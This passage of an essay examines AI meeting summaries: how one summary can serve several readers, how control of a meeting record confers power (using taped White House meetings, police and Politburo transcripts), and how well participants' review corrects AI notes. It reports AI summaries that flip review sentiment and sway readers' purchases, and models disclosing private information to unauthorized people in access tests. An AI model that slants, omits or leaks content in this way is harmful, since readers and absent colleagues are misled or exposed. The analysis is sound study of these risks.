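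Mowshowitz quotes a passage that may be more useful there. In it, OpenAI does not want a model to decide privately what a user "really" wants, but lets the model point out consequences the user has overlooked. If Eli asked for a line to send the client that left out the test date, the assistant could warn him that the client might start planning around 1 March, then let him decide. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases, and an accurate summary with an awkward omission is a difficult case.

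Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's constitution, the corresponding document for its Claude models, as putting more emphasis on character and virtue and less on rules of action. A considerate model might mention the tests without being told to. But good character would not be enough for it to decide whether the second tester or the client's notice deserves a place more, and Farah could not predict its choice as easily as the effect of a written rule.

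OpenAI is winding down group chats in ChatGPT, which let several users share a conversation. OpenAI says that nobody has been able to create or join one since 9 July 2026, but that it still wants ChatGPT to become more collaborative. Meeting assistants cannot avoid serving several people at once by dropping a feature, because a meeting always has several people in it.

### Separate summaries with a common core

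Another option is for the assistant to write a short core summary for everyone and add a section for each reader. Yang and colleagues use a similar arrangement in their tests. Each user has a private session with the assistant and receives a personalized update along with any changes to the shared information.

In the March example, suppose the core has two places. The simple count would again give both to Dana's group. The proportional score gives one to each side, because the pair *a* and *d* scores 5, while *a* and *b* score only 4.5. The test for misleading omissions also favors *a* and *d*, because the target could mislead without the test date beside it. Dana, Eli and Hana could get *b* and *c* in their own sections, and Farah and Goran could get *e*. Everyone would have every item they wanted, and nobody would read more than four items.

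This solves the problem of space, and it suits people who want different levels of detail. But it assumes that people who want an item in the summary want to read it themselves. Farah already knows that the team needs a second tester. She wants the point included so that Dana will read it and act on it. If *e* appears only in the engineers' sections, the request goes to the two people who least need to see it.

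A personal section should therefore include what others need its reader to know, as well as what interests the reader. Requests belong in the section of whoever can grant them, or in the core if nobody knows who that is. Dana would then see *e*, and whoever has to notify the client would see *c*. This makes each section a little longer and less personal.

The core also needs more than decisions. The people in the March meeting arguably decided nothing, since Dana only asked them to aim for a date. A list of decisions would either be empty or turn the target into a decision and leave out the tests. A better core would contain decisions, promises and unresolved conflicts:

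> Dana is aiming to ship on 1 March. Farah said tests end on 20 March. Nobody said how the two dates fit together.

People will still argue over the core, but they will be arguing over three sentences.

People will eventually see more than one version. Hana may forward hers to colleagues, or Dana and Farah may bring different ones to the next meeting. Readers can learn more by combining a version that covers the campaign with one that covers the second tester. But if one version has "aiming for 1 March" and another has "the release date is 1 March", they will have to work out which is right. An assistant that writes each version from scratch could easily create such contradictions, because it rewords the same remark each time. The software should instead copy the core word for word into every version, and the personal sections should not restate anything the core covers.

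Copying doesn't help if someone forwards only a personal section. Hana's colleagues might receive "The campaign starts on 15 February, and the company must tell us by Friday", with no mention of the tests. Software can keep the core attached when people share the summary through a link, but it can't stop them pasting a sentence into an email. Personal sections are therefore safest when they contain only details that wouldn't mislead anyone on their own.

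Writing for several people also puts their private information in one place. If Farah tells the assistant in confidence that she doubts the tests will finish even by 20 March, this could turn up in Dana's section. In the access tests by Yang and colleagues, which included people trying to trick the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 disclosed information to an unauthorized person in 36 percent of conversations. GPT-5.2 disclosed nothing but failed to serve 55 percent of authorized requests. Colleagues reading meeting notes rarely try to trick the model, but a safer design does not rely on it to withhold private information. One process can write the core from the transcript alone, and a separate process for each reader can add that person's section without access to anyone else's private notes.

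## What control over the record lets a person do

The writer of even a three-sentence core summary can say that Dana "is aiming for" 1 March or "decided on" it. Rowe, in *AI meeting scribes haven't created new power dynamics* (2026), argues that such choices bring power. Rowe recalls realizing years ago that whoever takes and shares a meeting's notes controls its narrative, because colleagues check the notes for what the group decided and who has to do what.

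Power over a meeting's record could mean being able to turn loose talk into a decision, give someone a task or the blame for a mistake, leave out disagreement, or influence what people later remember and choose. Researchers need a recording to compare with the text before they can show that a writer changed something, and they also need evidence that readers acted on the change before they can show that it gave anyone power. They have found many changes but have rarely traced the effects.

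### Four secretly taped White House meetings

Presidents Kennedy and Nixon secretly taped some meetings of the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign and military policy, while officials took minutes or notes. In *Minutes of History*, Gibson (2022) compared the tapes of four meetings with what the officials wrote. Gibson transcribed the tapes in full, including false starts and people talking over each other, and matched each remark in the written record to the talk it came from.

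| Meeting | Main subject | Writer | Length of tape | Words written per 100 spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 October 1962 | Starting the blockade of Cuba | McGeorge Bundy and John McCone, separately | 46 minutes | About 6 (Bundy) and 8 (McCone) |
| 25 October 1962 | Whether to stop two ships bound for Cuba | Bromley Smith | 19 minutes | 24 to 25 |
| 2 October 1963 | A public statement on Vietnam | Bromley Smith | 28 minutes | 24 to 25 |
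| 26 February 1971 | Vietnam, and peace between Israel and Egypt | An unnamed official | About 80 minutes | About 32 |

Bundy was Kennedy's national security adviser, McCone ran the CIA, and Smith was the council's executive secretary. The 1971 figure rises to 42 after leaving out a 20-minute military presentation that the minute-taker mostly ignored. Half an hour of talk is roughly 4,500 words, so a 300-word AI summary of it would be about as selective as Bundy was.

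The 1971 minutes look more complete than they are. The official laid them out like a script, with each speaker's name followed by words in the first person, so a reader could easily mistake them for a transcript.

Gibson describes how the writers kept some talk, deleted some, transformed some, and added words nobody had said. Most of the additions were helpful. For instance, when Bundy referred to "this ship", Smith wrote "the East German ship", much as an AI system might replace "this" with "the slides". Smith also kept phrases he seems to have liked, such as Kennedy's hope that everyone could support a report "with pretty good heart".

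Smith's handwritten notes from the 1963 meeting survive, and they show how a small change can happen without anyone planning it. Kennedy said, "we can all sign on". Smith jotted down "all sign on". When he wrote the minutes, he had to supply a verb and chose a stronger one, writing "We must all sign on". Kennedy also said that the group "ought to appear" to agree. Smith shortened this to "agreement" in his notes, then wrote "we are agreed" in the minutes.

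An AI system with a full transcript does not have to guess a missing verb. But some systems, including the fact-ranking system described earlier, also work in two steps. If the first step reduced Dana's last remark to "ship on the 1st", the second step could turn that into "the team will ship on the 1st".

Gibson warns that Smith's habits may have been unique to Smith, and four fast-moving discussions of foreign policy are a small sample. The minute-takers were also human and had no recording to check against. The study is therefore good evidence of what can happen when someone condenses talk, but it cannot show how often AI summaries go wrong in the same ways.

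### Turning talk into decisions

On 25 October 1962, the group discussed whether the navy should stop the *Völkerfreundschaft*, an East German passenger ship. The president's brother, Robert Kennedy, suggested letting it through. The president then restated his brother's idea, beginning "if we followed your ...". Smith wrote that "the President decided that we should not stop the East German ship".

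This was the only decision in Smith's minutes of the taped discussion, and the president had not made it. He later let the ship through, so the minutes turned out to match what happened. But an official who read them before then would have thought the debate was over. Smith made a similar mistake with the treasury secretary, Douglas Dillon. Dillon summed up part of Robert Kennedy's plan, and Smith recorded him as preferring it.

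The same thing could have happened in the March meeting if Dana had said, "So on Farah's dates we'd ship after the 20th." Dana would only have been working out what Farah's dates implied, but a summary might have presented a later release as Dana's choice.

The meeting of 23 October allows a different test, because Bundy and McCone each kept notes. Leaving aside decisions that only assigned tasks, they recorded the same five. Kennedy strongly stated his approval of only one, which let Defense Secretary Robert McNamara decide on a retaliatory strike if the president was unavailable. In the other cases, McNamara made a proposal, nobody objected, and Kennedy said little more than "okay" or spoke as if the matter were settled. Kennedy at first doubted that more surveillance flights were necessary. After some persuasion, he said, "why don't we do this filming thing then anyway", and both Bundy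 and McCone wrote that he had approved the flights.

Their notes often differed on other subjects. McCone gave more detail about which members of Congress and journalists to contact, probably because he had to contact them. Bundy, but not McCone, noted that Kennedy had asked for a report on how a blockade would affect Cuba.

The agreement on decisions suggests that Bundy and McCone shared an understanding of how Kennedy approved things. This limits a writer's power, since anyone who invented a decision would risk being contradicted by a colleague's notes. It also supports Dana, because by the same convention "let's aim for the 1st", followed by silence, could count as a decision. Whether it does depends on how Dana's team normally works, which an AI system may not know and Hana's colleagues almost certainly don't. Quoting Dana's words lets the team apply its own convention without misleading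 outsiders.

### Tasks, credit and blame

McCone's notes for 23 October include an "action" that is not on the tape. McCone wrote that General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed to take up a CIA request to station a representative with the military's planning staff and in its operations rooms. Bundy's notes do not mention it. Gibson suggests that McCone and Taylor may have settled the matter too quietly for the microphone to pick up, or before or after the meeting. The tape also has gaps, so McCone may not have made anything up.

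Even so, listing the request as an action presented it the same way as matters the whole group had discussed. McCone's agency stood to benefit, and a reader could not tell that the others might never have heard of the request. Similarly, if Eli and Farah spoke in the corridor after the March meeting, Eli could add "Farah to send the test schedule" to the summary. Farah might have agreed to it, but Dana and Goran would think they had missed something.

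In the 1971 meeting, the group was wondering whether fighting would resume when a ceasefire between Israel and Egypt ended. The minute-taker merged several people's remarks and credited some to the wrong person. The table compares part of the tape with the minutes.

| On the tape | In the minutes |
|---|---|
| Secretary of State William Rogers says the Arabs are unlikely to shoot first, and his subordinate Joseph Sisco repeats the point | Only Sisco makes the point |
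| Sisco says neither side is likely to start shooting | Rogers says it |
| Rogers and Sisco both say "you never know" | Only Rogers says it, and adds a sentence explaining what he means |

The two men agreed, so the mistakes probably did no harm at the time. They would have mattered if fighting had broken out the next week and someone had asked who had predicted calm. In the March summary, attributing Goran's agreement to Farah would make no difference until the release failed and a manager wanted to know who had given a warning.

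Smith's minutes may also contain a line that protects someone from blame. In 1963, Bundy worried aloud that Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to South Vietnam, would object to the planned statement. In the minutes, Bundy then suggests telling Lodge that there had been no time to consult him. Bundy cannot be heard saying this on the tape, and Gibson suggests that he may have asked for it to be added later. If so, he wanted the record to show more tact than he had shown in the meeting.

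Records of police interviews can affect whether someone goes to prison. *The politics of transcription* (Bucholtz, 2000) describes a California burglary case in which a public defender asked Bucholtz to compare a police transcript with a videotape of the interrogation. The suspect had offered to confess in return for a kiss from his fiancée, who was also in custody. On the tape, as Bucholtz heard it, the officer bargained with him and said he would not "make a deal with anybody" until he knew what he was dealing with. In the police transcript, the officer says he won't "make you deal with anybody", which sounds protective. The transcript also omits several other parts of the bargaining or marks them "unintelligible".

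The transcript came from a service that often worked for the local police. The defense gave the court a revised version and argued that the officer had coerced the confession, but the court convicted the suspect, who received a life sentence. The case shows how a few disputed words can change who seems responsible for a bargain, though not that the faulty transcript caused the conviction, since the court had both versions.

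Komter explains that Dutch interrogators usually type the record of an interview while they conduct it, so they have to report a conversation they are taking part in while also producing evidence for a criminal case. A host who edits a summary of their own meeting has a similar conflict, though usually with less at stake.

### Leaving out disagreement

Several people at the meeting of 25 October 1962 gave reasons for stopping the East German ship. Presidential aide Theodore Sorensen said it would show resolve without directly challenging Soviet prestige. Dillon warned against giving the Soviet bloc evidence that the navy was letting ships through. Bundy also objected, and the president acknowledged that the United States had to prove sooner or later that the blockade worked. According to Gibson, Smith left out all of these arguments.

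Smith also shortened the case on the other side. Several speakers feared that the navy might sink a ship with about 1,500 people aboard, but Smith recorded this concern only once, in a remark McNamara made before the tape started. Smith repeatedly noted the president's diplomatic reason for letting the ship through. A reader of the minutes would learn what the president favored but not how strong the other arguments were.

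Smith had no obvious personal interest in the ship. The omissions made the president and his advisers look more decisive, and Gibson suspects that Smith saw indecision as something to hide. If so, Smith was using his control of the record on behalf of the people in charge. An AI summary could favor Dana in the same way, since a writer can favor the most senior person without having a stake of its own.

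Gibson's evidence does not show that the omissions changed policy. Officials used minutes to learn what their superiors wanted, so an official who read them might have stopped preparing for an option that was still open. But Gibson does not identify anyone who did this, and the minutes did not feature in a later investigation.

Minute-takers can hide support as well as opposition. Smith and Nixon's minute-taker both tended to leave out short expressions of agreement, which makes it hard to tell who supported whom. Goran's contribution to the March meeting was this kind of remark, and without it Farah looks isolated.

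A united record can also be accurate. Gibson cites Laura Stark's work on the boards that review the ethics of research on people as another case in which minutes play down disagreement. *Behind Closed Doors* (Stark, 2011) describes how the boards' documents present them as a single actor. But *The Curious Case of IRB Voting* (Stark, 2012) reports that members of three boards she studied often started with serious disagreements and persuaded one another, and that their votes were almost always unanimous. "The board approved the study" would be a fair account of such a vote, even though it leaves out the disagreement and persuasion that came before, but nothing in the March meeting suggests that anyone persuaded Farah.

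Some official minutes record disagreement without naming anyone. The Federal Reserve (2015) lists the words that the minutes of its interest-rate committee use for counting members, from "all" through "many" and "several" down to "one". A summary of the March meeting could include the line "two participants pointed to the test date". This protects individuals better in a large committee than in a meeting of five.

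Even careful minutes lose information that outsiders could use. Apel, Blix Grimaldi and Hull (2022), in *How Much Information Do Monetary Policy Committees Disclose?*, compared a central bank committee's minutes with its transcripts on how far members agreed and how strongly they leaned toward higher interest rates. The transcripts helped predict later policy in ways that the minutes, economic forecasts and market prices did not. The people who write the minutes therefore control some useful information, whether or not they mean to hide anything.

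Control over who reads a record can matter more than control over its wording. In the 1920s, the Soviet Politburo sometimes made transcripts of its debates. According to Gregory's *Bolshevik Discourse Before and After*, any member could at first request a transcript, and members in the minority often did, to get their remarks in writing. The leadership then distributed it to party officials, unless the transcript exposed wide splits. The leadership prepared the transcript of a bitter September 1927 debate between Stalin and Trotsky for distribution, then withheld it.

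Each speaker could also edit their own remarks. The Hoover Institution describes how Trotsky once doubled the length of his, while Stalin cut about half of what he had said at a 1932 meeting and inserted a long speech praising his regime. Stalin was in a much better position to decide who saw the result. The transcripts helped him use power he already had, which came mainly from controlling appointments and agendas. A right to edit one's own words would likewise do little for Farah if Dana alone decided whether anyone received the summary.

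### What readers later choose and remember

*Meeting minutes as symbolic action* (McEachern, 1998) comes closest to a direct test of minutes as a source of power. It describes a theater administrator who used the minutes of a board meeting to influence board members to vote to disband the organization. Unlike Gibson's officials, the administrator had a clear aim and wrote for people who were about to make a decision.

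The case shows that someone can use minutes to persuade even members of the group who read them. Nobody knows how the same board would have voted after reading a different version, so we can't tell from this case how much the minutes mattered.

An experiment can answer that kind of question by giving people different versions. Alessa and colleagues, whose figures on changes in tone appeared earlier, also tested whether such changes affect readers' choices, using product reviews rather than meetings. According to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*, 70 people took part. Those who read AI summaries said they would buy the product 84 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for those who read the original reviews. One summary praised a headlamp as perfect for camping but left out the reviewer's complaints about the stiff headband and awkward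 charging port.

The gap of 32 percentage points overstates the effect of an ordinary summary. MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased* reports that the researchers looked for extreme cases, such as summaries that made clearly negative reviews positive. The models changed the sentiment in 26.5 percent of all the summaries they examined, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*. The participants also said what they would buy rather than spending their own money.

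The result probably applies best to people who were not at a meeting. Hana's colleagues know about the release only from what they read, much like a shopper who has never held the headlamp. If Eli's summary left out the tests, her colleagues would have no reason to delay their own plans. Farah would notice the omission at once. To test this directly, researchers could give absent colleagues different summaries of one meeting and ask what date they would plan around.

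A summary might also change what participants remember. People forget much of a conversation within minutes, according to experiments that Gibson cites, and they can be confident in memories that are wrong. John Dean, Nixon's former counsel, impressed the Senate with detailed testimony about White House conversations during the Watergate scandal. The psychologist Ulric Neisser later compared the testimony with Nixon's tapes and found that Dean had invented some details and placed key remarks in the wrong meetings. But Dean was right that there had been a cover-up and that Nixon knew about it.

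When people remember a conversation poorly, a written account may replace their memory of it. Two months after the March meeting, Goran may not remember whether Dana said "aim for" or "decided on", and might accept whichever phrase is in the summary. This is plausible, but neither the memory research nor Neisser's comparison tested it, since neither involved giving people a slanted summary of their own conversation and later asking them what they had said. There is therefore stronger evidence that summaries influence readers' choices than that they change participants' memories.

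### Speaking for the notetaker

A person can also influence a record without writing or editing it. *AI Summarization Optimization*, a 2025 essay by Schneier and Gadi Evron, predicts that people will phrase their remarks to suit the AI notetaker instead of trying to persuade their colleagues. They might say "key takeaway" or "action item", repeat short statements, contrast one point with another, and speak early or when the discussion changes topic. The essay compares this to writing web pages so that search engines rank them highly.

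In the March meeting, Dana could say, "The key outcome is that we ship on 1 March." The sentence is short, sounds like a heading in a summary, and comes at the end. The software might give it more weight than Farah would, because Farah would know that nobody had settled the problem with the tests.

Rowe accepts that people will do this but argues that the struggle is old, because people have always placed items on agendas strategically, controlled who gets to talk, and chosen words that favor a particular decision. Rowe says AI makes these tactics more technical, less visible, and easier to repeat in every meeting. An example from the Politburo gives some support to the claim that the struggle is old. In 1926, according to the Hoover Institution, Stalin's opponent Lev Kamenev had to answer an accusation that he had spoken "for the record".

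A reader of Schneier's essay who used to take minutes at university faculty meetings described doing much the same thing by hand. At the end of each item, the reader said aloud which main points and tasks would go into the minutes, and there was little argument about them afterward. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that speaking for the record can help everyone if the speaker does it openly. If Dana had said, "For the notes, I'm recording 1 March as decided," Farah could have objected.

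Researchers have measured some parts of this argument and not others:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI summaries favor some positions in a conversation | Measured, with modest effects in older models and a clear loss for middle speakers in parliamentary debates |
| Phrases such as "key takeaway" get a remark into a meeting summary | Inferred from how models handle other texts |
| People already speak this way to influence AI notetakers | Predicted, but not counted |
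| AI makes the tactics less visible and easier to repeat | Argued by Rowe without measurements |
| People speak differently when they know a lasting record exists | Measured among US central bankers |

To test for effects of position, Alessa and colleagues split each source text into thirds and measured how similar in meaning each third was to the summary. Between 4 and 6 percent of the news interview summaries were noticeably closer to the beginning than to the middle. The models were small or old, and a difference in similarity does not prove that a summary left out anything important, but the result gives someone like Dana a small reason to speak first.

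The claim about phrases makes sense, because a system that ranks decisions above context should give more weight to a remark that sounds like a decision. But Schneier and Evron do not describe a test in which a speaker says the same thing with and without the phrase. That test would be easy to run on a current notetaker. Finding out how many people use the tactic would be harder, because people also make short, repeated statements to help human listeners, and an observer could not easily tell which reason a speaker had.

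The best evidence that records change what people say comes from the Federal Reserve. Its interest-rate committee had taped its meetings since the 1970s, and members believed that staff erased the tapes after preparing the minutes. In October 1993, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had transcribed the tapes first and kept the transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the transcripts with a five-year delay. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) used software to compare what members said before and after they learned that the transcripts existed.

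Meetings became less interactive and more scripted, and members used more numbers. Economic conditions were also changing, so the researchers compared less experienced members, who had more to gain from a good reputation, with experienced ones. In the discussion of the economy, which members could prepare for, the less experienced members cited more figures and covered more topics. In the policy discussion, they interrupted less, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language.

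Newcomers also had more influence on what their colleagues, especially Greenspan, went on to discuss. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the benefits of better preparation were at least as important as the pressure to conform. By the same reasoning, Farah might arrive at the March meeting with a better test schedule but be slower to challenge Dana. This is only an inference, because the central bankers were speaking to a public that would read every word five years later, while Farah would be speaking to colleagues who might read three sentences the same afternoon.

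### The transcript as a check on the editor

Smith's colleagues could not disprove that the president had decided to let the ship through, because they did not know about the tape. An AI notetaker often leaves a transcript. If Dana changes "aiming for" to "decided on", Farah can find the original words there, and the risk of being caught may deter Dana from making the change.

But the protection depends on who can open the transcript. Kennedy controlled the tape recorder and sometimes switched it off during a meeting. A recording that one person can start, stop and consult gives that person more power over everyone else. If only Dana can open the March transcript, Dana can quote Farah's exact words in a later dispute, while Farah has to rely on memory. Letting everyone who attended open the transcript would remove that advantage.

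It also matters when people can see the record. The Federal Reserve's five-year delay may suit historians and economists, but it would be too long for someone trying to correct last week's summary. Scholars could not see the Politburo transcripts for almost 70 years. Granola lets people who receive a note see the part of the transcript behind a point, whereas a company can set Zoom to discard the transcript as soon as the summary is ready.

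A transcript can also contain the same mistake as the summary. If speech recognition attributes Goran's reply to Farah, the AI model will base its summary on that error, and checking the summary against the transcript will seem to confirm it. The police transcript in California looked like a word-for-word record, and only the videotape revealed the problem. Bucholtz admits that even her own version was not neutral. The only other person to check it was the public defender, who wanted it to be right, and Bucholtz left some of the police version's mistakes uncorrected because they did not affect the defense. Settling a serious dispute may therefore require the audio and a listener who has no stake in the answer.

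Like Granola's hover feature, a transcript exposes false statements more easily than omissions, because a reader who doesn't know that Farah mentioned the tests wouldn't know to search for them. Gibson had a similar problem because most of what people said had no counterpart in the minutes. To establish that the arguments about the ship were missing, he had to transcribe the meeting and search the minutes for them. Few colleagues would do that for a summary they were reading to save time.

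Participants can spot errors in the summary more easily than other readers because they have some idea of what it should contain. The transcript is most useful to Farah, who remembers giving the test date and can point to the line. It is much less useful to Hana's colleagues, who are most likely to plan around the wrong date. They benefit from it only if someone who was in the meeting checks the summary before it reaches them.

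## Whether participants' review makes the record more accurate

The March transcript protects Hana's colleagues only if someone like Farah opens the summary, notices a mistake, and either fixes it or asks Dana to. The change must also bring the text closer to what people said. Researchers have rarely watched people do this with AI meeting summaries, but they have better figures for medical notes and research interviews, which are useful comparisons.

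### Seven employees and their own meetings

The most relevant study, by Asthana and colleagues, was published in April 2025. Seven Microsoft employees each chose a recorded meeting of their own, one to two weeks old, and pasted its transcript into a prototype that produced two recaps. One listed highlights and tasks, and let the user see up to three remarks on either side of each item. The other divided the whole meeting into chapters by topic, with short summaries that expanded to show the transcript. In 90-minute interviews, the researchers asked the employees to add what was missing, fix what was wrong and delete what was irrelevant, thinking aloud as they worked.

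The five who wanted to edit jointly thought that visible changes would help a team agree on its most important tasks. Most of the seven were also more willing to edit if it would help other people. But one said they would fix a summary only if that took less time than starting again, so people might do the least to correct the worst summaries.

Additions and edits consistently made the recap more relevant to the person making them, but not necessarily more accurate. One employee added that a discussion had begun a month earlier, which was useful background but came from the employee's own knowledge. Others rephrased tasks to make them easier to act on. If Farah did the same, "tests end on 20 March" might become "move the release or the tests", which nobody in the meeting had proposed.

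Participants had different reasons for deleting tasks. Two said they might delete a task because they had finished it, three because it was redundant, and two because it was inaccurate. One said they would take more care over deleting than editing, because "I might delete something that is important to others". Colleagues who noticed a line missing from a shared summary could not tell why it had been deleted.

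Six of the seven were comfortable adding or editing even when they were unsure what had happened or did not remember it clearly. This is a good reason not to treat every edit as a correction, because correcting a summary requires better evidence than the summary, and someone who is unsure may only be guessing. One participant found a chapter easy to fix because reading it had brought back that part of the meeting. This participant had attended while driving and paid only partial attention, according to the study's list of meetings. The memory may have been right, but some of it may have come from the AI's text.

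Readers of the March summary wouldn't be able to tell whether Goran had made an edit from partial memory or Farah had checked it against the transcript.

Asthana and colleagues did not compare the edits with the recordings, so nobody knows how many made the recaps more accurate. The seven employees all had technical backgrounds, and five of their meetings had only two or three people. Each worked alone, so no colleague could object to an edit. The prototype also used small, older models, which used the wrong pronouns for four of the seven. Current models probably leave fewer mistakes to correct, but people would still want to make a recap more relevant to themselves, so these revisions may now make up a larger share of edits.

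### How often people check and correct AI notes

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. About 75 percent of those who answered a question about checking AI output said they did it at least some of the time. The survey covered AI output of every kind, not just meeting summaries, and people may overstate how careful they are. Kelley and colleagues note that there has been little research on how people check AI output in everyday use.

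Some people who read meeting notes missed the meeting, so they can't check the notes against their own memory. *Gen Zers are using AI to skip meetings, get promoted faster* (Lazarus, 2025) reports that three in ten respondents to a survey by Software Finder, an online software directory, admitted to skipping a meeting and relying on AI to take notes.

People may also check less when the software does more of the work. *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement* (2025) describes an experiment with three levels of AI help in taking notes. The experiment provided some evidence that people with fully automated notes accepted the AI's text with few changes, while those with an intermediate level of help refined it more. Most meeting assistants are closer to full automation, though Granola, whose users type rough notes for the software to expand, is closer to the intermediate level.

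Medicine has better figures, because many doctors now use AI "scribes" that draft notes from their conversations with patients. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* covers 960 such notes. Doctors left 15 percent of them untouched. They typically changed 9 percent of the AI's words, but the average for individual doctors ranged from 2 to 69 percent. Some of that variation reflects specialty, since ear, nose and throat doctors changed far more than family doctors. A light edit may mean that the draft was good or that the doctor barely read it.

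*Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed British family doctors, including 141 users of ambient AI tools. Of those users, 44 percent said they found errors in 10 to 30 percent of documents. Forty-one percent corrected nearly all their documents, while 16 percent corrected a tenth or fewer. More than a third said the software made more errors when several patients or carers were in the room, which suggests it may also make more errors in meetings.

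Doctors seem more willing to add text than to remove it. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added about 18,000 words across 248 notes and deleted about 2,300. At least half the notes lost no words. If meeting participants did the same, review would make summaries longer and leave most of the AI's wording in place.

Careful review can remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of research on AI notes in health care, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. In a simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft. At that rate, five people would spend more than 22 minutes in total on the March summary, though a three-sentence core would take less.

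But even doctors also edit for reasons other than accuracy. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that they made changes for clinical, legal and workflow reasons. They fixed errors and restored missing details, but they also rewrote text to suit the norms of their specialty, and those facing more scrutiny over billing and legal risk reported more such editing.

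### Social care, where the worker checks the record

A doctor who checks a note was one of the two parties to the conversation. The same is true of social workers, whose records can affect what help a family gets. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organization that studies the social effects of AI, looked at how social workers use AI transcription tools. In 2025 it interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, according to CASCAIDr (2026), which advises people on social care law.

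According to a passage quoted in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*, the social workers took full responsibility for what the tools wrote, but they differed widely on how reliable the tools were and what human checking involved. Some had seen the AI misrepresent people in ways that could lead directly to harm, while others were less aware of the risk. Many welcomed the time they saved, but the Institute called current approaches to evaluation "limited and light-touch", according to the Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*.

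Suppose a father tells a social worker that he sometimes struggles at weekends, and the AI writes that he "struggles to cope". The social worker may approve this as close enough. The father would be more likely to object, but he doesn't write the record and may not see it until someone has relied on it. The Institute interviewed staff, so its study can't show how often this happens or how many mistakes the people in the records would have caught.

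The public does seem to want someone to check AI summaries. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) examines attitudes to these tools in social care. According to slides published by CELCIS, a Scottish center for children's care, the researchers randomly gave 1,127 carers one of three accounts of an assessment of someone called Alex. In one, the social worker took notes by hand. In another, an AI tool wrote a summary and the social worker checked it. In the third, nobody checked the AI's summary.

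The carers were fairly happy with the AI summary if the social worker had checked it, and strongly disliked it otherwise. None of the three versions let Alex check the summary, and the experiment measured whether the process seemed fair, not whether the record was accurate.

### Patients who read their doctors' notes

Many American patients can read what their doctors write about them. They are a useful comparison for Farah, who may also have to read someone else's account of a conversation she took part in. The comparison is loose, because clinicians wrote most of the patients' notes, and the notes covered examinations and test results as well as conversation.

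*Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) reports on a 2017 survey of patients at three US health systems. Of the 136,815 patients invited, about 22 percent responded. Among the 22,889 who had read at least one note in the past year and answered the questions about errors, 21 percent said they had found a mistake, not counting misspellings, and another 13 percent weren't sure. Of those who reported a mistake, 42 percent considered the worst one somewhat or very serious.

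These figures count patients who had ever found a mistake, so they don't show what share of notes were wrong. The researchers also didn't check the patients' reports against the records, so some may have been disagreements rather than errors. But many reports were specific. One patient noticed that a summary listed two cancerous lymph nodes when the full report listed three. The doctor had read only the summary, and the patient's discovery changed the treatment.

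In 24 of the 356 reports of very serious mistakes that the researchers could classify, patients said the note described something that had never happened, such as a discussion of risks. Another study cited by Bell and colleagues gives these reports some support. It compared doctors' notes with recordings of visits by people posing as patients, and found that some notes contained findings from examinations or questions that never took place.

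Patients also object to notes that overstate what they agreed to. *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records* analyzed 1,655 comments that patients attached to their own records. In about 36 percent, patients pointed out errors or missing information, or disagreed with the record. One patient wrote that "we didn't agree" to start a medicine, because of its side effects. Farah could make the same complaint about a summary that said the team had agreed to ship on 1 March.

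### Interviewees who review their transcripts

Patients' reports show what people notice, but not what they would change if they could edit the text. In *Interviewee Transcript Review*, Hagens, Dobrow and Chafe (2009) counted the changes interviewees made to their own transcripts. They interviewed 51 senior people in Canadian health care about cancer screening policy, for an average of 50 minutes each. A professional transcribed each interview, and the interviewer checked the transcript against the recording. The researchers then emailed the transcript to the interviewee and asked for any corrections within two weeks.

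Twenty-nine people never replied. Six said they had no changes, and 16 sent back revised transcripts containing 342 changes in all. The last column of the table shows how the distinction between correction and revision applies to the researchers' categories.

| Change | Number | Correction or revision |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed a transcription error or gap | 39 | Correction |
| Added a detail the speaker had not recalled, such as a name | 11 | Revision, though probably true |
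| Changed a detail the speaker had given | 6 | Revision, though probably true |
| Reworded or clarified a statement | 204 | Revision, usually of style |
| Removed a statement | 39 | Revision |
| Added a new statement | 43 | Revision |

Only about one change in nine brought the transcript closer to what the person had said, partly because the interviewer had already fixed most transcription errors. Hagens and colleagues conclude that review added little to the transcripts' accuracy, and that most of the people who made changes left a text that no longer matched the conversation.

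Many of the revisions would be harmless in a meeting summary, which has to reword speech anyway. If Farah had given the wrong date by mistake, her colleagues would want the right one. But the summary should make clear that she gave it later, or readers may think Dana had heard the correct date before choosing 1 March.

The removals are more worrying. Seven people deleted something, usually an opinion, and two of them deleted especially important or controversial comments. The study's ethics rules barred the researchers from using the deleted material, which is a reasonable protection for someone who has volunteered for an interview. But if participants in the March meeting had the same right, Dana could remove "let's aim for the 1st", and Farah and Goran would lose the evidence of what Dana had asked them to do.

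Three people made 130 of the 204 rewordings, and two made 26 of the 39 removals. If meeting participants behave similarly, the final text will mostly reflect the preferences of whoever enjoys editing or has the most to protect.

Hagens and colleagues suggest that researchers who only want an accurate transcript should check it against the recording themselves, then ask people about specific gaps. For the March summary, someone might ask Goran, "Were you agreeing that tests end on the 20th, or that the release should wait?" Goran could answer in a few seconds without reading the whole text. But a speaker's own mistakes are harder for others to find, and the speaker may have to read the full text to catch them.

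### What reviewers miss

Omissions can be hard to spot even for people who took part in the conversation. *For the record* makes this point about clinicians, and the Microsoft employees had similar trouble. Four of them added a note or task to the highlights, but three had to look at the raw transcript to think of something to add.

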